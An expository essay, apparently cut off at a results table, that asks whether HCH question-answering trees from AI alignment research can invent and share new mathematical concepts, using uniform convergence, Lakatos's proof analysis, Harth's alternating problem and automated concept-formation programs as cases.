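# Can HCH Trees Invent and Share New Concepts Through Bounded Messages?

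## How HCH works and what a new concept would be in it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about how much a person could work out with help from copies of herself. The person gets a question and a short time to answer it. She can pass parts of the question to copies of herself, who each have the same short time and can consult further copies, so the consultations form a tree. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that try to help the people who operate them), proposed HCH as an exact definition of a person's considered judgment. It is also an idealised picture of what certain methods for training AI systems aim at.

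Much of the argument over HCH is about how much thinking can still be done when it is divided among copies. New concepts are a hard test because mathematicians and scientists often get unstuck by defining something new, and people who meet such a definition for the first time may need days or weeks with it before they can use it freely. No copy in the tree has that long, and copies can pass each other only text of limited length. Perhaps one copy can find a definition and write it down so that others can use it without rebuilding the understanding behind it. Otherwise, the inventing has to happen inside one mind in the tree, with more time or more power than the original scheme gave it.

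### The tree

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which Christiano first published in 2016, describes a hypothetical man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he could use the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end.

Richard_Kennaway, a commenter on the post, pointed out that if Hugh's first move is to put his question to the machine, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. Vaniver, another commenter, agreed that this strategy creates an endless chain of copies and described one that works, in which Hugh answers whatever he can, splits anything too complicated into smaller questions, and reports back when he is stuck. Christiano added that when the chain of questions never ends, a whole class of solutions fits the definition, and somebody would have to rule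 out the bad ones.

A worker is the human or model who does one short piece of work. A node is one place in the tree, consisting of a worker, the question she received and the answers she got back. A message is the text that passes between nodes. Its length is limited because a worker must write or read it in the time she has. Authors differ on how much time she gets. Rafael Harth, in the same thread, wrote the scheme as $\mathrm{HCH}_{h,t}$, where $h$ is the human and $t$ is the time each copy gets. "HCH" therefore names a family of schemes, and a claim about it means little unless both $h$ and $t$ are specified.

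People also use the name "HCH" for two different trees. In weak HCH, a node answers once and can't be asked again. In strong HCH, a worker can ask the same node further questions, and messages can contain pointers, which are short references to stored data or to other nodes. A worker can pass a pointer along without opening it. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu also gives the workers of strong HCH an external memory that they can all read and write. Zhu warns that most readers take "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

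The difference is large for concepts. In the weak tree, a definition coined deep in one branch can reach another only by travelling up and then down through every worker in between, each of whom must think it worth repeating. The strong tree has shortcuts, but it preserves less than it seems to when real people play the parts. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning, notes in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* that nobody can store a human's state of mind and resume it later. Ought's remedy is to give the follow-up question to a different person with the written record, and to accept the loss of whatever the first person thought but did not write down.

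### Why the workers are short-lived and the messages explicit

Nobody can build HCH itself, since it needs endlessly many copies of one person, so training methods aim to approximate it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the most straightforward method. A model $M$ is trained to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, which is a human who answers a question with access to $M$, and the process is then repeated with the improved $M$. The human and her model assistants together are called an amplified node, and training a fast model to do what that node does is called distillation. If all goes well, each round is roughly equivalent to adding one level to the tree, because the human now consults a model that has already learned to answer like a human with access to the previous model.

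Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, calling it Iterated Amplification. They built a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems, with no external reward function, and reported that their systems efficiently learned complex behaviours in algorithmic environments. Success on algorithmic tasks is weak evidence about whether the method can produce definitions that nobody has thought of yet.

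Zhu points out that the distilled model is a general learning system whose internal reasoning need not look like a tree of messages. The tree appears only at the amplification step, when several copies of the current model divide a task among themselves. A distilled model might therefore use a concept that appears in no message.

HCH relies on the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that people can split hard thinking into small, mostly independent tasks and still solve the problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a question about supersymmetry, a topic in particle physics. Someone who has never heard of the field cannot learn enough in fifteen minutes to give a good answer. In the thought experiment, she can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, who each have fifteen minutes of their own and whose answers arrive immediately. Each copy can have 100 assistants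 too, and so on. Ought leaves open what this arrangement could and couldn't do. Harth likewise calls it unclear whether there is any human who, with an hour per copy, would make the tree superintelligent at answering questions.

Ought says it gives people fifteen minutes rather than a month because it needs training data. Applying machine learning to deliberation requires records of deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A laboratory can gather thousands of fifteen-minute episodes in which people split questions and combine answers, but not thousands of ten-year research careers, whose decisive moments mostly leave no record anyway.

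An overseer can also read explicit text. Ought sketches a command that turns an entire tree of questions and answers into a data structure, so that other workers can search it for faults that no one could see from a single position in the tree. Ought doubts that this would be easy, because reasoning about a huge computation in small pieces is probably hard for the same reasons that solving any complex problem in small pieces is hard.

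The same design shows a drawback of short-lived workers. A worker who asks a subquestion has to wait for the answer, which takes time when the workers are real people. Among the options it considers, Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a different worker continue from the notes. This destroys any internal state the first worker had built up, which Ought thinks is probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes. It is surely acceptable for multiplication, but a worker who is halfway to understanding a problem may have made most of her progress in her head, and she may not yet know what to put in the notes.

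### A conjecture and its lemmas

Arithmetic is an easy case for the tree. A worker asked for 351 × 5019 can ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the results. Vaniver applied the same pattern to mathematical proof. In this example, Hugh thinks he cannot prove a conjecture directly but could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends each lemma to a separate copy of himself. The copy who receives A finds that he could prove it from Aa, Ab and Ac, and sends those off in turn. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it and writes the proof down. The copy working on A gets back a mix of proofs, disproofs and undecided cases. He can use these to write his conclusion about A, or start new copies on new parts.

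Vaniver noted that messages normally pass only when a copy starts or finishes, and only up and down the tree, so different branches might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

That only wastes labour. The example leaves out a more serious problem, because everyone in it already has the words for what they ask. Hugh, for instance, has to be able to state lemma A before he can send it off.

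Consider a conjecture that is false as it stands: if each function in a sequence is continuous, and the sequence converges at every point, then the limit is continuous too. The functions $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ on the interval from 0 to 1 refute it. Each has an unbroken graph, but the limit is 0 everywhere except at $x = 1$, where it jumps to 1. A tree could find this counterexample by Vaniver's procedure and report the conjecture false. The mathematically interesting part comes afterwards. The conclusion does hold if the functions converge *uniformly*, which means that one stage of the sequence serves for all points at once:

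$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists N \;\; \forall n \ge N \;\; \forall x : \; |f_n(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon .$$

Ordinary convergence lets $N$ depend on $x$, while uniform convergence requires a single $N$ that works for every $x$. Nineteenth-century mathematicians arrived at this condition by asking where a proof of the false claim went wrong. The lemma procedure doesn't include that step. A worker can report that a lemma failed, and her parent can try other lemmas, but they will all be stated in the old vocabulary.

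Zhu suggests that when a problem seems to resist splitting, a worker can turn "make progress on this problem" into "think of angles of attack" and "try each one". She can then split the first of these into looking at features of the problem and asking whether she has solved anything similar. This is good advice, and it probably covers a great deal of ordinary mathematics. But a search for something similar returns what the worker already knows. If the missing piece is a distinction that nobody in the tree has drawn, she needs another way to find it.

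### From no calculus to general relativity in ten levels

As an example of a tree with limited resources, cousin_it, another commenter on Christiano's post, proposed ten levels, with each person thinking for one day and sending ten queries to the next level. Christiano guessed that a tree of roughly this size could start with people who knew no calculus and arrive at general relativity, provided that their messages could contain pointers. He said that this depends on the human and is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic.

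The arithmetic helps to show what he was guessing at. One person stands at the top, ten on the next level, a hundred on the one after that, and a billion at the bottom. The total is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111$$

person-days, or about three million years of work. Nine tenths of it falls to people on the lowest level, who have nobody left to ask. Historians would find it hard to argue that physics consumed three million years of thought between Newton and Einstein. In bulk labour, then, the guess is not extravagant.

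The top worker, however, has only one day and ten answers. If she works eight hours, she has an average of 48 minutes per query to think of the question, phrase it and read the answer. Anything she learns from the tree's three million years of work must fit in ten answers short enough to read in that time. The same limit applies to every worker who has others below them.

She can ask her questions one after another, so the first answer can shape the second question, and a finding in one branch can steer the work in the other nine. The tree can therefore carry out a very long chain of reasoning, as long as each step is small enough for one worker to handle in a day. Pointers ease this limit somewhat because a worker can forward a result she has not read, which is presumably why Christiano asked for them.

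cousin_it was unsure how optimistic to be, since one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at different levels of the tree. The thread contains no reply, and a reply would have been worth having. Somewhere in the middle there must be a worker who started the morning without calculus and has to contribute to a theory whose very statement uses it. What does she do before lunch?

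Zhu considers nearly the same puzzle, in which a tree has to design a rocket and one of its workers does not know calculus. He answers that this would be difficult for weak HCH but that strong HCH could do it. The shared memory would hold the accumulated knowledge, and the humans would carry out steps of a larger process that none of them understands, like ants in a colony. On this view, the worker in the middle only has to be able to do her step correctly and does not need fluency. Zhu adds that he is still somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

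His FAQ also gives a more general argument for optimism, that every difficult insight is a chain of smaller and easier ones. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that at each step down, to 160, 140 and 120, a person needs 100 years to match one year of the person above. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in $2{,}000 \times 100^3$, or two billion, years. A sceptic can reject these exchange rates, which are only assumed. Even a sceptic who accepts them can object that the argument describes one continuous thinker who remembers what she has already understood. Zhu responds by having one copy make partial progress and then share it with another. But cousin_it doubted that people could pass on partial understanding of a new idea in that way. The relativity estimate depends on whether they can, and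 neither man offered evidence beyond intuition.

### What "new" can mean

One quick argument holds that the tree never needs a new concept. Logicians call an ordinary definition eliminable because replacing the defined term with its expansion changes neither what the sentences mean nor which of them can be proved. A worker could replace every use of "converges uniformly" with its definition in symbols, which contains only numbers, inequalities and quantifiers. If she had those at the start, it is unclear in what sense she lacked the concept of uniform convergence.

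One reply is that expansions get long. Suppose we start with one notion and add thirty one-line definitions, each of which uses the previous one twice. Written out in full, the last definition contains $2^{30}$ copies of the starting notion, a little over a billion. Reading one copy per second without stopping would take 34 years. No worker could read the expanded message, though in principle it contains no more information than the thirty lines.

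Real mathematics behaves much like the illustration. *Compression is all you need* (2026) measured entries in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that the proof assistant Lean can check. For each entry, it compared the depth of the underlying definitions with the entry's length when fully expanded into primitive terms. The median length grew exponentially, roughly doubling with each layer. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counted layers somewhat differently. In its count, powers of natural numbers have a height of 3 because they unfold into multiplication, which unfolds into addition. Across 53,962 regular definitions, the median height was 7, nine in ten were below 23, and the maximum was 60. The ten tallest were all in measure theory. Thirty layers is therefore deep but within the range found in Mathlib. At seven layers, doubling each time gives only 128 copies, which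 a patient worker could handle without the names.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) uses place notation for numbers as its model of how a new concept shortens expressions. In bare arithmetic, the number $n$ is a string of $n$ successor marks after a zero. In decimal, its length grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so a million takes seven digits. The paper reports a proposal that human mathematics can broadly be shortened exponentially in this way, whereas formal mathematics at large can be shortened only polynomially. If that is right, people have worked mainly in the parts of mathematics where naming things greatly shortens what they have to write.

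But a new concept's value cannot lie only in shortening messages, because uniform convergence takes just one line to write out in full. A tree without the name would save almost no space by coining it. It would gain the knowledge that this condition is the one worth having, out of countless others that a worker could write in one line.

A dispute in the philosophy of mind depends on the same distinction. Jerry Fodor argued for decades that nobody ever learns a new concept. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) separates three versions of his argument. The 1975 version starts from the premise that learning means forming and testing hypotheses. To test whether "dax" means "small or red", a learner must already be able to think of things as small or red. Evidence changes how strongly she believes each hypothesis but never adds one that she could not already formulate,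 so learning cannot increase what her language of thought can express. In 1981 Fodor added that nearly all everyday concepts lack definitions, and he concluded that they must be primitive and innate. He exempted terms that people had designed to be definable, such as "prime number", and the exemption would also cover uniform convergence. By 2008 he had withdrawn the exemption and held that anyone who can think of a thing as green or triangular already has the concept *green or triangular*, so even compound concepts cannot be learned. Only this last version implies that nobody can learn a concept defined in analysis.

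Rule and Piantadosi first concede that a mind whose basic operations can express every computation, and which has unlimited memory and time, has no expressive power left to gain. For such a mind, acquiring a concept in Fodor's sense is incoherent. The matter is different for actual minds, which have tight limits. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols cannot think a thought that needs six primitives. If it forms two groups of three and names each group, the same thought becomes a combination of two symbols. The names are eliminable, so in philosophical terms nothing new has entered, but the mind can now think a thought that it couldn't before.

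Ought points out that recursion together with pointers is computationally universal, so an unbounded HCH tree as a whole is like the unlimited mind. Each worker in it is like the five-symbol mind. Fodor's conclusion may well be true of the tree, even though a new name still determines what any worker can do.

Rule and Piantadosi also replace the yes-or-no question of whether someone has a concept with a quantity. Let $T(c)$ be the information needed to specify a concept $c$ completely, and $R(c)$ the information a learner must still take in from her surroundings to pick $c$ out. The degree to which she possesses it is

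$$T(c) - R(c).$$

They explain this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. With a plain word processor, the typist has to supply almost all of those bits. With a program that has one unlabelled button per chapter, the user supplies only the order of the nineteen chapters, about 57 bits. With one button per sentence, the user must supply the order of some 4,850 sentences, roughly 52,000 bits. (The paper gives 36,316, which uses the natural logarithm, while its chapter figure uses base 2. The correction doesn't change the argument.) All of these programs can display the same texts, but they differ enormously in how much of *The Hobbit* they already contain.

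In the tree, a worker's surroundings are mostly the messages she gets. A worker who knows limits and quantifiers can learn uniform convergence from its two-line definition, but one who knows only arithmetic also has to learn limits and quantifiers, which may take more than a day. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that $R(c)$ may even exceed $T(c)$ for relativity, the concept in Christiano's estimate. Their reason is that people tend to think in terms of Newtonian time and space, and so need more information to acquire the concept than a full specification of it contains.

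The measure covers only selecting and representing a concept. A program with a *Hobbit* button does that perfectly but can't discuss the plot, so the measure doesn't capture fluency, which was cousin_it's worry. The grouping story also takes place inside one mind, which coins a symbol and still has it the next day. A worker in HCH runs out of time after coining a symbol, so the new name can only be useful afterward to other workers, who receive it through text.

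For a tree to count as having invented a concept and passed it on, then, three things have to be true.

1. The tree produced the definition. That the workers could have written it down all along does not count against them, since that is true of every definition. It would count against them if the question had contained it, or if the human behind the copies had once taken a course in analysis and remembered it.
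2. Later workers do better with the definition than they would without it, given the same time and the same questions. They solve problems that they otherwise fail, or solve them with fewer queries. A name that only shortens the messages, and changes nothing about what anybody can do, is an abbreviation.
3. Those workers do not need its derivation. A worker who receives the definition of uniform convergence should be able to use it without retracing the failed proof that led to it. If each of them has to spend her day rediscovering why the condition matters, the tree has passed on an exercise, and she has no time left for the question she was asked.

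## How a tree could come up with a new definition

A tree could reach a new definition in at least three ways. Its workers could analyze a failed proof and name the condition it lacked. They could notice the same pattern in many places and name the pattern. Or they could generate large numbers of candidate definitions and score them. People or programs have done each of these things, but it is unclear whether workers with an hour or a day each could do them too.

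### Analysing a failed proof

In an 1821 textbook, Augustin-Louis Cauchy claimed that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions is continuous. With $f_n$ as the sum of the first $n$ terms, his claim is, on a modern reading, the false conjecture that $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ refutes. In *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), an appendix to his book *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos used Cauchy's claim to illustrate how mathematicians find concepts.

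The pattern Lakatos describes starts with a conjecture and a rough proof, which splits the conjecture into lemmas. When someone finds a counterexample, mathematicians go back to the proof and look for the "guilty lemma", a step that the counterexample also violates and that may have been unstated until then. They add that lemma to the theorem as an explicit condition. This condition is the new concept, which Lakatos calls "proof-generated".

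A tree could follow the same recipe. Suppose that the top worker has the conjecture and some general advice to treat refuted conjectures in Lakatos's way, but has never heard of uniform convergence. (This division into tasks is only an illustration.)

She first asks for the most natural proof. The worker who gets this task fixes a point $x_0$ and tries to make $|f(x)-f(x_0)|$ smaller than a given $\varepsilon$ by taking $x$ close to $x_0$. She goes by way of one of the functions in the sequence:

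$$|f(x)-f(x_0)| \;\le\; |f(x)-f_n(x)| + |f_n(x)-f_n(x_0)| + |f_n(x_0)-f(x_0)| .$$

Because the sequence converges, she picks $n$ large enough to bring the two outer terms below $\varepsilon/3$ each. Because $f_n$ is continuous, she then takes $x$ close enough to $x_0$ to bring the middle term below $\varepsilon/3$. The total is less than $\varepsilon$, and she reports a proof.

Meanwhile, another worker has been looking for a counterexample. The powers $x^n$ on the interval from 0 to 1 are among the simplest continuous functions to try, and they provide one.

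The top worker now has a proof and a counterexample that contradict each other. She sends both to a checker, who works through the proof line by line using the counterexample. He takes $x_0 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, so each term has to stay below 0.1. The last term is $1 - 1 = 0$. The middle term is $|x^n - 1|$, which gets small when $x$ is close enough to 1. The first term is $x^n$ for $x$ below 1. It drops below 0.1 at $n = 22$ if $x = 0.9$, at $n = 230$ if $x = 0.99$, and at $n = 2{,}302$ if $x = 0.999$. The checker reports that the problem is in the first term, because $n$ has to grow without limit as $x$ approaches 1.

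The next question is why the proof seemed to work. Its author chose $n$ before deciding how close $x$ must be to $x_0$, because that distance depends on $n$. The same $n$ therefore has to work for every $x$ near $x_0$, but ordinary convergence only guarantees an $n$ for each $x$ separately. A last worker writes down a condition under which a single $n$ works for every point, and names it.

Someone who knows limits could do any of these tasks in an hour, and none of the questions contains the answer. The top worker asked roughly five of the questions. Vaniver's lemma procedure lacked this step.

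### One failed step, several possible conditions

That story is a little too simple, because the broken step doesn't determine the repair. To rescue the proof at $x_0$, a worker needs only that for every $\varepsilon$ there is one $n$ and some neighbourhood of $x_0$ throughout which $|f_n(x)-f(x)| < \varepsilon$. This minimal repair makes the argument valid, but it is hardly a useful hypothesis. When the $f_n$ are continuous and converge at every point, it holds at $x_0$ exactly when $f$ is continuous there, so a theorem that assumes it comes close to assuming its own conclusion.

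Uniform convergence is a stronger condition than the step requires. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions $x^n(1-x^n)$ converge at every point to 0, which is continuous. But each of them reaches a height of ¼ somewhere in that interval, so they don't converge uniformly.

A worker who looked only at the failed proof would have little reason to prefer the stronger condition. The reason comes from other theorems. For example, mathematicians often want to find the area under a limit function by taking the limit of the areas under the $f_n$. Uniform convergence on the interval makes this legitimate, and the minimal repair does not. The functions $n^2x(1-x)^n$ tend to 0 at every point, so the minimal repair holds everywhere, yet the area under each graph is

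$$\int_0^1 n^2x(1-x)^n\,dx = \frac{n^2}{(n+1)(n+2)},$$

which tends to 1.

In a later stage of Lakatos's pattern, mathematicians check whether the condition they found also occurs in the proofs of other theorems. A concept that occurs in several proofs turns out to be basic. For the tree, the failed proof yields a shortlist of candidate concepts. The tree still needs workers on other theorems, and someone has to take the shortlist to them.

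### Two decades between the exception and the repair

Splitting a discovery into hour-long tasks is easy when one knows how it ended. Historically, Niels Abel pointed out in 1826 that Cauchy's theorem had exceptions, but Philipp Seidel did not publish the repair until 1847. According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021), Cauchy himself said nothing about the matter until 1853. *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, credits Joseph Fourier with knowing some of the exceptions even before 1826.

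Abel, a great mathematician, had a counterexample to the theorem. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains that Abel responded by recommending that the theorem be restricted to functions that can be expanded as power series. This avoids the exceptions but also excludes many functions for which the theorem holds. On Lakatos's account, it was Seidel who went back to the proof.

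Modern notation also helps with the tasks above, because an inequality that displays $x$ and $n$ side by side lets the reader see that one depends on the other. Cauchy required the remainder $r_n$ of the series to be smaller than any given $\varepsilon$. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, note that a complete formal version would have to add a quantifier over $x$. The two kinds of convergence differ only in where that quantifier goes. A worker who inherited Cauchy's wording might check every line of the proof and find nothing missing.

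Historians still disagree about what Cauchy did in 1853. He added that certain sums of terms must "always" become infinitely small, and many scholars have taken this to be uniform convergence. Bascelli and colleagues object that his text contains no alternating quantifiers and uses infinitesimals throughout. To show that a series like Abel's fell outside his revised theorem, Cauchy evaluated the remainder at $x = 1/n$, a point that moves as $n$ grows, and got about 0.62 where the theorem required an infinitesimal. The same method works on our example, because at the moving point $x = 1 - 1/n$ the function $x^n$ tends to about 0.37 rather than 0. So Cauchy could detect the failure without considering the order of quantifiers. nLab also reports an argument by Lakatos that the confusion rests on different conceptions of the continuum. If that is right, it is not clear that there was a guilty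 lemma on Cauchy's own terms.

Karl Weierstrass, whom many regard as the real inventor of the modern concept of uniform convergence, reached it by a route other than the failed proof. He developed it in his own work and his Berlin lectures, and he seems never to have referred to Cauchy's theorem or to Seidel.

It's unclear how much this delay should count against the tree. Lakatos thought that mathematicians discovered the method of analysing proofs only in the 1840s. If so, much of the delay came before anyone had the method, and a worker who starts with it is better off than Abel was. We also can't tell from the dates how many hours Seidel needed once he sat down with the proof. However, Currie stresses that nobody can apply Lakatos's rules mechanically and that they don't reliably lead to true or interesting results. A worker who follows the rule to look for a hidden lemma still has to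 find words for it.

The example is decent evidence that a tree can find a concept one short step from its existing vocabulary, such as one reached by moving a quantifier, but much weaker evidence that it can find concepts further away.

### The alternating problem

Each question in the derivation depended on earlier answers. The top worker couldn't have asked where the counterexample breaks the proof before she had a counterexample and a proof. Rafael Harth thinks this dependence is a basic obstacle for HCH. He compares a worker who has an hour and a tree below her with a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. Both alternate between asking questions and solving them. The lone thinker can switch millions of times, while the worker can switch only as often as an hour allows. Harth calls this the alternating problem.

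In return, the worker gets finished answers from her tree, whereas the lone thinker might make only slight progress on each question. To compare the two, Harth needs to know what a finished answer is worth. He uses a number $y$ for progress on a question and a number $d$ for its difficulty. The thinker has solved the question once $y \ge d$.

Harth considers it absurd to suppose that each good answer adds a fixed fraction of $d$, because every problem, however hard, would then take about the same number of answers. Harth gives three exercises to show why. Asking how to make the denominator real nearly finishes the task of writing $1/(a+bi)$ in the form $c+di$. Asking what "nilpotent" means is only a small step toward proving that a certain kind of operator is never nilpotent. Asking about known gaps between primes brings a person almost no closer to deciding whether every even number above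 2 is the sum of two primes.

He prefers a model in which each answer adds a fixed fraction $c$ of the progress so far, since people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. After $t$ questions,

$$f(t) = f(t-1) + c\,f(t-1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(t) = (1+c)^t$$

if progress starts at 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that $c = 0.5$ for the worker and she has time for 20 questions. Her progress grows by a factor of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. A lone thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each question has $c = 0.0005$ and needs about 16,200 questions to get equally far. At ten seconds a question, this takes 45 hours. But the lone thinker can keep going, and another 45 hours multiplies her progress by 3,300 again. To match the lone thinker's progress after a million questions, the worker would need each of her 20 answers to multiply her own progress by about 70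 billion.

In Harth's picture, the tree can therefore only answer questions up to some level of difficulty. It succeeds at each level as long as workers who get perfect answers can produce perfect answers themselves. At some level, however, a worker needs too long to build up an understanding and fails even with perfect help, so the tree can't answer questions at that level or above.

Deriving uniform convergence took about five rounds, well below any such limit. The model matters for problems where nobody knows how many rounds they will need.

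Even there, it leaves out the important fact that a worker whose hour is up can hand her notes to a successor. Suppose the successor recovers some fraction of her progress from the notes and then multiplies it by 3,300. The chain keeps gaining as long as each successor recovers more than one part in 3,300. If reading the notes uses up half of the successor's questions, she multiplies progress by only about 58, so she has to recover more than one part in 58. That still sounds easy, but notes of limited length may only be able to bring a reader up to some fixed level, no matter how much their author understood, in which case the chain stalls after the first few successors. Whether alternation is a real limit then depends on what is lost when an insight is written down, which Harth treats separately as the translation problem. He did consider strong HCH, but thought it would mostly just help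 with missing context.

### Asking how to approach the question

An obvious response is to let the tree help choose the questions. A worker who doesn't know what to ask can send a meta-question, such as "What is the best way to think about this?" Zhu, for example, advises asking for angles of attack.

Harth has two objections. First, if thinking consists of asking and solving in turn, with the questions getting better along the way, then finding the perfect question in advance should be about as hard as solving the problem. Second, a meta-question asked late in the process can't be the same as the one asked at the start, because it has to include everything the worker has figured out since then. Writing all that down is hard and takes time she doesn't have.

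He supports this with his experience of writing the series of posts in which the argument appears. Two early drafts answered subproblems he had set himself. Neither turned out to be a good subproblem, and he thinks he wouldn't have found that out without writing the drafts.

This seems right about specific questions but too pessimistic about general ones. For example, "Put the counterexample through the proof line by line" answers a meta-question in one sentence. It applies to thousands of problems, and a worker can use it without knowing how anyone came up with it. If someone had given Abel that sentence, he might well have arrived at uniform convergence before Seidel.

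General advice only helps up to a point, however, as a puzzle in Asvin G.'s essay *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* shows. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A mathematician whose attempts keep failing will know to look for an invariant, some quantity that every placement preserves. The one that works here is based on colour. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them all. A meta-question can lead a worker to look for an invariant, but somebody still has to think of colouring the board.

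### Naming a pattern that keeps coming back

In another example from Asvin G., the new concept comes from what the failed attempts have in common. The people of Königsberg wondered whether anyone could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Trying routes taught them almost nothing, because each failure ruled out only one route. Leonhard Euler saw that a walker who enters a landmass has to leave it, so every landmass except the first and last on the walk needs an even number of bridges. All four landmasses in Königsberg had an odd number, so the walk was impossible. Mathematicians now represent each landmass as a vertex and call its number of bridges the vertex's degree. Counting the vertices with odd degree settles any such puzzle quickly.

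A tree would be very good at trying routes. But a parent who has workers try a hundred routes and hears only that each one failed knows no more than the people of Königsberg did. She could find the pattern only if the reports also included where each worker got stuck and how many bridges there were at that spot. Workers would have to volunteer these details, or she would have to ask for them before she knew that they mattered.

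The same thing can happen across different problems. Asvin G. suggests that programs could search for similar structures in many proofs and turn the common part into a definition. He guesses that "normal subgroup" got its name because group theorists kept needing the same hypothesis. A tree might also find uniform convergence this way. One branch works on the continuity of limits and patches its proof by requiring an $n$ that doesn't depend on $x$. Another branch works on areas and adds the same requirement. Both branches may see the condition only as a patch, but a worker who read both proofs could recognise it as a concept. This also helps with choosing among repairs, because the condition's appearance in two proofs is some evidence that it is useful.

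By default, no worker in a tree reads both proofs. In the ten-level tree from the relativity estimate, a detail from the bottom passes through eight workers on its way to the top. If each of them thinks it worth repeating half the time, the top worker hears of one such detail in 256, and she needs two that match. Ought's idea of turning the whole tree into a data structure that workers can search would avoid this problem. However, a search for identical text would miss matching patches written in different notation, and a search for similar ideas needs somebody to define what counts as similar.

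### Trying everything

Harth's conclusion that HCH would not be superintelligent assumes that the tree is not allowed to use brute force. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the argument for his Alignment Newsletter, saw no reason for this restriction. The hope is to approximate a tree of perhaps $2^{100}$ workers, or about $10^{30}$. Even with a billion workers, Shah didn't expect the tree's reasoning to look like one person's, and he thought approaches closer to brute force were much more feasible at these sizes.

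A binary tree with 100 levels has about $2^{100}$ nodes, but no one has to run the tree. Each round of training adds about one level, so with perfect distillation, training would take 99 rounds. Shah multiplied this by about 100 to allow for imperfect distillation and still thought the total reasonable.

Suppose a definition is a string of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ such strings, so the tree could give each worker about one candidate to write down, but would then have no workers left to judge them. Adding an eleventh symbol would require a tree a thousand times as large, which means ten more levels.

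The symbolic definition of uniform convergence given earlier is 26 symbols long and uses only fifteen different ones. Even if the tree were told which fifteen, it would have $15^{26}$ strings to try, about three times $2^{100}$. Blind enumeration therefore narrowly fails to reach a definition that students meet early in an analysis course.

Nobody would try all of those strings blindly, since nearly all are gibberish and a search limited to grammatical ones would go much faster. The tree could do even better by starting from the definition of ordinary convergence, which has four quantified variables ($x$, $\varepsilon$, $N$ and $n$). There are 24 ways to order them and 16 ways to choose "for all" or "there exists" for each, which makes 384 variants, including uniform convergence. A few hundred workers could check them all in an hour.

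So whether brute force is practical depends almost entirely on where the search starts, and a failed proof is a good source of starting points. The checker's report that $n$ depends on $x$ would direct the search to the order of the quantifiers. Shah's reply is strongest when the tree combines the two methods in this way, but it seems weak for a concept that isn't a small variation on one the tree already has.

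A small experiment on special relativity suggests the same thing. *How are scientific concepts birthed?* reconstructs Albert Einstein's step from an artificial "local time" to the idea that time itself is relative, as a sequence of eight formal operations. Programs then searched for the sequence, with 150 runs per method. Without the researchers' built-in constraints on the search, plain enumeration rarely succeeded even with a large search budget, while a method that combined probabilistic guidance with a neural network did much better. The researchers knew the target and supplied a list of operations, which Einstein did not have, so the experiment tests search through a given space.

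### Programs that generate and score

Douglas Lenat's 1977 program AM was an early attempt to form mathematical concepts automatically. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relying on 243 hand-picked heuristics to discover concepts and prove conjectures in elementary set theory and number theory. HR, a program from 2000, used a small set of rules to build new concepts from old ones and hand-written measures of which were interesting. For both programs, people had to write down in advance what makes a concept worth pursuing.

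Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to have a program learn this. Their system, FERMAT, keeps a growing network of definitions, conjectures and theorems. It has nine rules for making new definitions. One puts "there exists" in front of a variable, which turns "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there is a $z$ such that $x$ times $z$ equals $y$". This means that $x$ divides $y$. Four more rules make conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle. The number of possible next steps grows very quickly, so FERMAT needs a score to decide which concepts to build on.

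The researchers had a language model write short programs that compute such scores. They ran each program inside FERMAT for 60 seconds at a time, counted how many known concepts and results it rediscovered, and asked the model for variations on the best ones. The targets were 180 items from an introductory text on number theory and 67 about a particular finite field. In a version called EvoAbstract, a language model also looked through the best scoring programs for useful parts, gave them names, and put them in a library for later programs to use. The average numbers of items found were:

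| How FERMAT chose what to build on | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from a finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best hand-written score (simplicity) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Scores that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved scores | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved scores with named parts (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

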